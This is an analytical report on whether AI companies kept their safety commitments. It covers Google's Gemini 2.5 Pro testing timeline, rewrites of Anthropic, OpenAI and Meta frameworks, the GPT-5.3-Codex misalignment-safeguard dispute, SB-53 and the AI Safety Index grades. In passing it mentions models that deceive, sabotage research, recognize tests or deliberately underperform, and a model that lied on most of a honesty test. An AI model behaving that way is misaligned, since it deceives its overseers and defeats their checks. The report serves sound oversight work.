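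A late report is weaker evidence of unfinished tests if companies often report late after testing on time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of companies that had not finished testing by release report late, and so do 40 percent of those that had. A rater who starts with even odds should then put the chance of unfinished tests at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent. Companies that test on time do seem to report late sometimes. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and said it had tested the tool rigorously before release.

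The May card is better evidence about the timing. Google's safety framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Google wrote in the card that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

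Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro partly on the strength of tests on an older model. When Google tested 2.5 Pro, the model reached no critical level but passed the alert threshold for assisting cyberattacks. Google does not say when it got that result. If it was after 25 March, the public was using the model before Google knew the model had passed the threshold.

The first card suggests otherwise, because it includes dangerous-capability evaluations among the tests held "prior to release". But that card is about the "Preview", so "release" could mean the preview in April rather than the experimental release in March. The May version omits that phrase. Google rewrote much of the section, so the change may be purely stylistic, but the phrase was the card's only indication of when the tests took place.

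Google may have complied even if it ran its dangerous-capability tests late. The Seoul text requires companies to "assess" risks, and inferring a model's risks from a slightly weaker model is a kind of assessment. That inference is less convincing for a model that Google presented as a big leap over its predecessor. The lawmakers' letter describes the duty as "conducting safety tests", which is stricter than the Seoul wording.

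The best verdict on paragraph I is "cannot be determined". Google probably did some safety testing before release, since it repeatedly said it had, and it routinely tests models during training. But it is unclear whether it had adequately assessed the most serious risks by 25 March.

### Whether the text requires government access

AISI's late access does not by itself breach paragraph I, which says companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The UK government text gives independent evaluators and home governments as examples of who might conduct them, and defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. The signatory is Google, an American company, so its home government is the US government, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Any duty to give AISI early access to the model would have to come from elsewhere,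 such as the unwritten Bletchley promise.

Critics can reply that this reading gives the sentence almost no force, since a company can always decide that outside evaluation is not appropriate. Google's own practice supports their case. According to the technical report, its external testing program covers the most capable Gemini models with the largest jumps in capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was such a model, so Google evidently considered outside testing appropriate. It is hard to explain why that testing would be appropriate only after hundreds of millions of people had access.

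This is a good argument for giving AISI earlier access, but the words "as appropriate" still set no deadline. It also doesn't prove that no outsider tested the model before release, because Google's statement about late access concerns AISI, and TIME's report gives no dates for the other three testers.

### Paragraph VII: public transparency

In paragraph VII, companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs, with exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information. Google told Fortune and TIME that the release was experimental and that a report would follow. It did not rely on either exception in those replies.

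The first card contains five automated comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one, violations of Google's content policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points. The card has no results from dangerous-capability tests, only a promise of a report "coming soon". The April update provided those results, including the cyberattack alert.

The White House commitments of 2023 also call for companies to publish the results of adversarial testing, but they set no deadline either. The technical report includes some of these results. In automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a violation rate of 24.3 percent for dangerous content, down from 43.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

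Most people would take a promise of transparency about pre-release checks to mean that they could read about them when the model came out, or soon after. Google could argue that it met paragraph VII in full, because it eventually published a great deal and no deadline applied, but a company that planned to wait a month or more could have said so when it signed.

"Partly met" is a fairer rating, and the missing dates justify it even if the rater ignores the delay. Paragraph I mainly requires an assessment before deployment. Google published results without showing which ones it had by deployment, so readers can't check whether it met that requirement.

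### Paragraph VIII: outside involvement, "if at all"

Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks. A company that used no outside testers would still have to say so.

The first card does not mention outside testers. The April update refers to "third-party external testers" without naming them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that page 10 of the updated card has half a page on external evaluations. On that page of the May version, Google mentions outside testers of weapons risks but says it reports "solely on internal evaluations" there.

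The technical report gives much more detail. Outside groups, including civil society organizations and companies, had access to the model for several weeks and could turn off its safety filters. Google paid them, but they chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently. In the chemical and biological weapons tests, experts played attackers trying to plan a mission and found the model's instructions too general to enable a malicious actor.

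However, these groups tested Preview 05-06, not the March release or the final version. Its label suggests a date of 6 May, six weeks after the March release. This matters because later versions can be more capable. The May card reports that the March version solved four of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, while the technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of six. Some of that gain may come from changes in how Google ran the test.

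PauseAI's strongest charge is that Google's silence about government involvement in testing was an explicit violation of paragraph VIII. Google did not answer when Fortune asked in April whether AISI or its US counterpart had evaluated the model. The technical report describes the outside groups without mentioning a government. Google disclosed AISI's role only in August, in reply to the press.

Still, "explicit violation" is a little too strong for the paragraph as a whole. The paragraph requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, and Google did so in some detail for the private groups. It does not require companies to name every tester or answer reporters. Google had not met the paragraph's requirements when it published the first card, and had partly met them by the end of June. In its August statement, Google filled some gaps but did not say what AISI tested or when.

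### What each source can prove

| Source, from weakest to strongest on timing | What it can prove | Evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | That the company made a claim on a certain date | Testing before release; AISI and three named firms took part |
| Model card or technical report | Which tests and results the company is willing to put on record, and for which version | Detailed results, almost no test dates |
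| Report by a named outside tester | That someone else tested the model, and when, if the report is dated | Three testers named by Google, without dates |
| Confirmation by a government body | Whether and when that body had access | AISI's access known only from Google's statement |

A government body usually has no commercial stake in the launch, so it is a good source on whether the company gave access to the model. It may still want to stay on good terms with the company, and its confirmation may reveal nothing about the quality of the tests. An outside tester's report is better evidence of quality, although a rater should check who paid for it and whether the company could edit it.

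The ranking also depends on whom a statement helps. A press statement is weak evidence when a company uses it to defend itself. Google's admission that AISI got the model only after release is much stronger evidence, because it undermined the company's own defense. A rater can reasonably accept that admission without further proof and still ask for more before accepting that all the necessary tests took place in time.

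Some trackers count only documents that companies publish themselves, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Under that rule, the statements to Fortune, TechCrunch and TIME all drop out:

| Seoul paragraph | Verdict on all the evidence | Verdict on Google's published documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| I: assess before deployment | Cannot be determined | Cannot be determined |
| VII: public transparency | Partly met | Partly met |
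| VIII: explain outside involvement | Partly met; AISI's role disclosed in August | Partly met; no government role disclosed |

The labels stay the same, but the reasons for them change. On paragraph VIII, Google no longer gets credit for disclosing AISI's role and the names of the three testers, and critics can no longer cite the admission that AISI had no access before release. On paragraph I, the only direct support left is the phrase "prior to release" in a card that Google has since replaced. A tracker with yes-or-no questions might have given Google a yes in April because of that phrase and a no in May, although nothing about the tests had changed.

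### How Google reports on newer models

Google has since published dangerous-capability results in separate reports. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after Google's Frontier Safety Framework, describes the threat scenarios behind the company's tests and acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

On 13 October, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing, work with other third parties, and external tests for weapons risks. It also covers whether the model recognized tests or deliberately underperformed on them. The report is a clear improvement on the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not mention outside testers. For paragraph I, a rater would still need the dates of the tests and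 the version each tester received. The report's cover gives only the month, so the day of publication has to come from elsewhere.

Google also keeps some discretion over whom to involve. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside parties "where required or appropriate", which is close to the Seoul wording.

Two weeks after the Argon post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model with stronger cybersecurity skills. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google gave it first to cyber defenders. This limits who can use the model, which the "experimental" label did not do in 2025, but it again raises the question of what counts as deployment. The lawmakers' letter counts a model as deployed once the public can use it, so a release to selected defenders would not yet count. The Seoul text refers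 to deployment without the word "public", and a defender who runs the model on a real network is arguably using a deployed model. On that reading, Google had to assess Carbon's risks before the first defender received it.

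## Company safety policies that are rewritten or read in two ways

A rater who knows what a company did and when must still decide which wording of its policy to apply. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A new version of the policy took effect the same day and extended the limit to six months. Under that version, the tests would have been almost three months early.

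The three-day lapse matters little, and Anthropic disclosed it itself. It is more serious when a company rewrites a promise that others relied on, because the company can then follow its current policy in full even though it has dropped its earlier promise. Companies did warn that their policies could change. METR noted that the developers of three early frameworks might update them as they learned more about the risks.

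### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety work fell behind. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

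The new version divides safeguards into two lists. The first has measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections on models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. The second has recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

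Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. On biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

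Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. The old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous ability could force a costly slowdown. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of The Midas Project's findings, reports that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

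The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research center GovAI, points to a footnote about competitors. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards was about to pass the same threshold.

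Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional, but that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct that impression. The blogger thezvi wrote more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Any company has that freedom, so the sentence does not restore the promise.

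### Promises that depend on rivals or on cost

Under its earlier framework, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if it rated the model "high" or below after safeguards, according to its summary for the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025). It could release a model only if the rating was "medium" or below (Fortune, 2025). Two months after the summit, OpenAI replaced these rules with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It may now release a model with High ability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

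This change is smaller than it seems because the old ratings also took safeguards into account. The clause on rivals matters more. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce the risk.

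OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions, and its leadership can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a stronger criticism, summed up in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

Google's clause is broader. In its February 2025 framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its argument that some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them is plausible for the security of model weights, since a thief who fails at one company can try another with an equally capable model. But the clause covers all the protocols in the framework, and it does not require Google to announce that it is relying on the clause.

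The phrase "commercially practicable" in Meta's framework qualifies only the security measures, not the promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

In July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". The texts support this finding to different degrees:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later or conditional text | Is the finding supported? |
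|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause | Yes |
| OpenAI | No further development above "high" after safeguards | Halt at Critical, but safeguards may drop if a rival's are weaker | Partly |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul commitments: no deployment above its own risk thresholds | Adoption "may depend" on other companies | Partly |
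| Meta | First framework: stop development at the critical threshold | Security limited by what is "commercially practicable", in the same framework | Not by this text |

"Voided" fits Anthropic, and "weakened" fits OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta's qualification was already in its first framework, so it is not evidence of a retreat, and the charge against Meta would have to rest on a later version. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development and deployment in all four frameworks. The institute itself asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Meta, to reverse their retreat on pausing.

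OpenAI's promise to halt was tested soon afterward. In July 2026 two critics told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have reached Critical in cybersecurity. In August OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

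The promise therefore seems to have had some effect, although pausing "some" work is less than halting development. OpenAI had also written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August it was still preparing the new version.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also change what a promise requires by reinterpreting it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The disputed requirement is in the framework's table of risks and safeguards:

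| Column in OpenAI's table | Text for High cybersecurity ability |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its handling of all other risks |
| Safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

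In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex's High cyber rating required misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI had already written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its policy's wording was ambiguous, and that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts.

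OpenAI's reading has some basis in the table, where the reason given for the safeguards in the risk column involves autonomy. But the line that imposes the requirement does not mention autonomy, although it does set a condition on large-scale internal use. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High ability. If the disputed line applied only to that combination, it would add little.

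*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, described cybersecurity as the only category "that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This description fits the critics' reading better. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored California's law, also said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

The model's autonomy would have mattered on either reading of the framework, which lists a lack of autonomous ability as one argument OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI to make that argument, with evidence, in a report on its safeguards, while OpenAI read it as requiring no such report once it had concluded that the model lacked autonomy.

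The evidence for that conclusion was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and wrote in the same safety report that US government testers had seen the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. That progress does not meet OpenAI's full definition, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, but it makes it harder to say confidently that the model lacked the capability. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards for internal use.

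OpenAI did not meet this requirement if the text is given its ordinary meaning. Under OpenAI's reading, the verdict is "cannot be determined", because nobody had a reliable test of the ability the requirement depends on. A fair entry would add that OpenAI had no definitive proof of High ability and applied the rating as a precaution. If raters ignore such caution, companies have a reason to wait for proof before admitting that a model may be dangerous.

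Companies can dispute which models a rule covers even when its threshold is precise. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent on the same test. Google first told The Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run more evaluations.

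### What California's SB-53 adds

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. If The Midas Project was right and the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's framework under the law, OpenAI may have broken state law as well as a promise. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

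Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Claiming that the wording was ambiguous could help a company qualify for that exemption, but it would help less against a charge that the company had not followed its framework, because the exemption covers statements. Under the amendments, companies also send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models to a state office in confidence, so the public may never see the most relevant evidence in a dispute about internal use.

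Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before California's SB-53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has also designated a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the law. This document describes one level of cyber ability in nearly the same words as High in the Preparedness Framework, but it has no counterpart to the disputed line on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could now depart from that line without necessarily violating its legal framework. A rater who writes that a company "broke its framework" should therefore name the document.

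### Which text to judge by

A rater can judge a company by the text that applied when it made its commitment, the text in force when it acted, or the latest text. For companies that signed the Seoul commitments, the first is the framework they had in May 2024. The choice can reverse a verdict:

| Conduct | Text at signing | Text in force at the time | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes evaluations three days late in 2024 | Not met | Not met | Met |
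| Invented case: in March 2026 Anthropic keeps its current protections, releases a model whose risks it considers too high, and explains why in a risk report | Not met | Met | Met |
| OpenAI uses and releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Cannot be determined | Not met | Cannot be determined |

When OpenAI signed the commitment, its policy limited releases to models rated "medium" or below. OpenAI has since abolished that rating, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex would have received it. OpenAI has said it will clarify the policy, and under that clarification, whether the release complied would depend on the model's autonomy.

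Judging a company by the latest version of its policy is easiest, but it lets the company erase a breach by editing the text. Using the version in force when the company signed the commitment protects people who relied on the original promise, though it can tie the company to tests that no longer work. The version in force when the conduct took place is the fairest standard for judging that conduct, because it is the one staff could follow. A rater should read that version in its ordinary meaning, since outsiders cannot rely on an intention that a company reveals only on the day of a release.

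That standard doesn't capture the weakening of the policy itself, so a tracker needs a second entry that compares the new text with the old one and with any promise to governments. Anthropic can revise its own policy, but it can't amend on its own the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. It explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but a framework without a general promise to pause at best partly meets the Seoul promise.

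### When a revision is fair

A ban on revisions would make frameworks worse. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy with ones it considered a stronger assessment, although its policy could be read as requiring a formal update first. A rule that punished such changes would keep companies using poor tests. Revisions can also add checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

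Williams and Freund make a similar case for version 3.0. They were rather negative at first, but came to think that being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that competitors will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

A revision is easier to accept if the company gives advance notice, explains its reasons, keeps the old version available and doesn't make the change just before a test is due. Anthropic explained the changes in version 3.0 of its policy at length, and it lists every version since 2023. But it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and it provides no marked-up comparison for it, although it does for several smaller updates.

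The timing was also poor. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public had an analysis of that model, but for later models the company had removed a duty that it might soon have had to fulfill.

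OpenAI's clarification came even later, in the same report that announced the model it affected. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises to publish a justification within 30 days after a material update, which would not prevent such a late clarification. A simple safeguard would be to apply the old text to every model whose testing began under it. If the company had since found a better test, it could also run that test and report any departure from the old one.

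## The AI Safety Index: expert grades built on what companies report

The Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers found that four companies had weakened their promises to pause, gives AI companies letter grades for safety. Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index with a C+. A few hundredths of a point decided some of the grades. Much of the evidence on outside testing comes from the companies' survey answers, which the institute cannot verify.

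### How the institute builds the index

The institute picked nine companies, mainly those with the most capable models, and gathered evidence on them until 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders
- Current Harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use
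- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published policy
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling far more powerful AI
- Governance and Accountability (4): company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): openness, voluntary commitments and lobbying

Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain in their field. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may base the risk-assessment grade mostly on outside testing and another mostly on the company's own tests. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace a grade to a finding. They can with yes-or-no scoring, as in the study of the White House commitments, but that method doesn't measure how good the tests were.

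The institute chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored California's SB-53. The Information Sharing domain includes an indicator that covers companies' positions on laws like SB-53. Because the grades are confidential, outsiders don't know whether Revanur graded that domain.

The institute turns the reviewers' letter grades into numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and so on), averages them for each domain, and then averages the six domains. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, outside testing before release would count for 1/36 of the overall grade, or about 3 percent. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to testing, and the risk-assessment grade is a better one.

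| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

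Reviewers grade against an absolute standard, not against what each company promised, so a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still get a D. In risk assessment, a C means partial tests with "little external input", and a D means fragmented tests with no external review.

The evidence for this domain has two large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The institute also found no company that had brought in outsiders to check the accuracy and quality of its tests, so even the leaders' results on dangerous capabilities are mostly self-reported.

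### A few hundredths of a point

On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7. The institute gives each company the highest grade whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is therefore a C+, although it is only 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because it is 0.02 short of a C+.

If the institute rounded to the nearest letter grade instead of rounding down, six of the nine overall grades would change. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail, so rounding down is what produces one of the institute's key findings, that three companies failed, one each from the US, China and Europe.

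Rounding average grades down is legitimate, but it can produce a grade that most reviewers didn't give. If two reviewers give a company a B- and a third gives it a C+, the average is (2.7 + 2.7 + 2.3) ÷ 3 = 2.57, which the institute would print as a C+.

A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, Winter 2025. OpenAI's score has since fallen by 0.03 to 2.28, which is a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

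A change of 0.03 may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. The winter rules required grades from at least three reviewers in each domain. If three reviewers grade a domain and one raises their grade from a C+ to a B-, the domain average rises by 0.13 and the overall score by 0.02, which is the amount by which OpenAI fell short.

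The change in risk assessment was larger, with Anthropic and OpenAI both falling from a B to a C+. A B starts at 3.0 and a C+ ends just below 2.7, so each company lost more than 0.3 points in that domain. A small change in score across a grade boundary can't explain a drop of that size, although the new panel may explain part of it.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+. The results tables give only letter grades for the domains, so the lead could be anything up to 0.4 points. The Summer 2025 edition was more useful here because it gave numerical scores for risk assessment of 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind.

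The letter grades are also the easiest part of the index to get wrong. The text of the 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+, but the report's table gives it a C. The Future of Life Institute's website describes a scale without pluses and minuses, which would give all three leaders a C. Anyone citing the index should quote the numerical score and treat companies a few hundredths apart as tied.

### Eight questions on outside testing

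On 20 April, the institute sent companies a survey for the 2026 edition with 35 questions, most of them multiple choice. Companies could skip any question, and the institute published the answers in full. Seven questions cover outside testing before release, and an eighth covers whether that testing finished before the model was in broad use inside the company.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, answered that it had commissioned no outside testing, so the rest did not apply. The other four companies answered as follows, OpenAI for GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta for Muse Spark:

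| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, among others | AISI | Eight firms, including Apollo Research, Irregular and Scale AI |
| Ties to testers | No financial ties to three of them | Pays testers, whatever they conclude | Blank | Blank |
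| Deepest access | Model without refusal training or filters | Model with safety filters off | Blank | Model without refusal training or filters |
| Longest access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Blank | Blank |
| Freedom to publish | Varies; results from before release need approval | Google publishes its own summary | After company review; Anthropic also publishes a summary | Blank |
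| Query limits | Higher than customers', but capped | Higher than customers', but capped | Blank | Higher than customers', but capped |
| Logging of testers' work | None on request, if feasible | None | Blank | Blank |
| Finished before broad internal use | No | Blank | Blank | Yes |

The testers' names are the most useful answers, because a reader can look for a tester's report or ask the tester about it. Some testers publish their reports. METR released its full report on GPT-5, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its winter evidence, and OpenAI quotes METR as writing that the company's review did not change METR's conclusions. OpenAI also describes the outside tests of GPT-5.5 in that model's card.

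There is almost no public evidence about query limits, logging and contract terms. Only the testers could confirm what a company reports about them, and some testers have signed confidentiality agreements. Readers can see that the company answered these questions but can't check whether its answers are true.

For two of the questions, companies also report a best case: the longest access any tester had, and the deepest. A company that gave one testing firm 15 days and four others two days each could truthfully answer "more than two weeks". The firm with the longest access may not be the one with the deepest.

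Readers can sometimes learn from what a company's answer leaves out. OpenAI says that the two government institutes and METR have no financial ties to it. For Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, it says only that they have no governance ties. OpenAI probably pays those three, since it offers every tester compensation and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

Meta's answer is harder to accept. The first question asks about independent organizations with no financial or governance ties to the company. Meta listed Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49 percent stake in 2025. It also left the question about ties blank. Its other testers may well be independent, but a "yes" to the first question doesn't establish independence.

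Google did not mention AISI in its answer. But it wrote "including" before naming three testers, so AISI may still have had access to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How self-reports tilt a rating

Companies can choose which facts to give. OpenAI answered all eight questions on outside testing, Google DeepMind seven, Meta four and Anthropic two. Anthropic also pointed to its model cards, which describe what AISI received, including one version of the model with its full reasoning visible. That is a fair way to answer, but it leaves Anthropic's financial ties, query limits and timing unknown.

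They can also choose the most favorable wording. One survey question is whether the company released the same version of its model that it had put through final safety testing. Google ticked the option for companies that had changed the model and "explicitly mentioned and described all further changes" in their documentation. In the comment box, however, Google wrote that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention the changes, which it called very minor, and pointed to a fuller report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The institute's evidence sheet repeats the ticked option without the comment. Reviewers also received the survey answers, so they could have noticed the discrepancy, but a reader who relies on the evidence sheet would not.

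The question about the Seoul commitments, on how far each company has carried out its safety framework, has a similar weakness. OpenAI answered "in progress", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and Google "fully implemented". Google added that it meant the measures required by "the policy and the risks we have detected". Anthropic and Meta were supposed to list what they had not yet done, but neither did. The survey doesn't show whether OpenAI is behind the other three or applied a stricter standard to itself.

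Copying the answers introduced further errors. The evidence sheet on the Seoul commitments lists Google's framework as "in progress", not fully implemented. In the published survey, Google's comment about changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears in OpenAI's column, although according to the evidence sheet OpenAI released the version it had tested. The institute also writes that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before internal use, but Meta had disclosed it too. These look like honest mistakes, and readers can find them only because the institute published the raw answers.

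### Companies that don't answer

| Edition | Answered | Share | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 3 of 7 | 43% | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| Winter 2025 | 5 of 8 | 63% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| Summer 2026 | 5 of 9 | 56% | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

Five companies replied to each of the last two editions, but Meta replaced xAI in the second, which makes changes over time hard to interpret. In the winter survey, xAI reported that outside testers had spent more than five weeks with a version of Grok 4 that had no refusal training or filters. That was more generous access than any 2026 respondent reported, but xAI did not name the testers, so nobody could check the claim. In 2026 xAI didn't reply, and the institute found no details of outside testing in its model card. xAI may have cut back its outside testing or only stopped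 reporting it.

The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 average 1.83 points overall, and the four that did not average 0.58. This 1.25-point gap doesn't show how much answering raises a score, because companies with better practices have more to report. Anthropic's scores are the best evidence against a large effect. It came first in Summer 2025 with 2.64 without answering the survey, and got 2.67 in the next edition after answering it. xAI answered in Summer 2025 and got an F for risk assessment.

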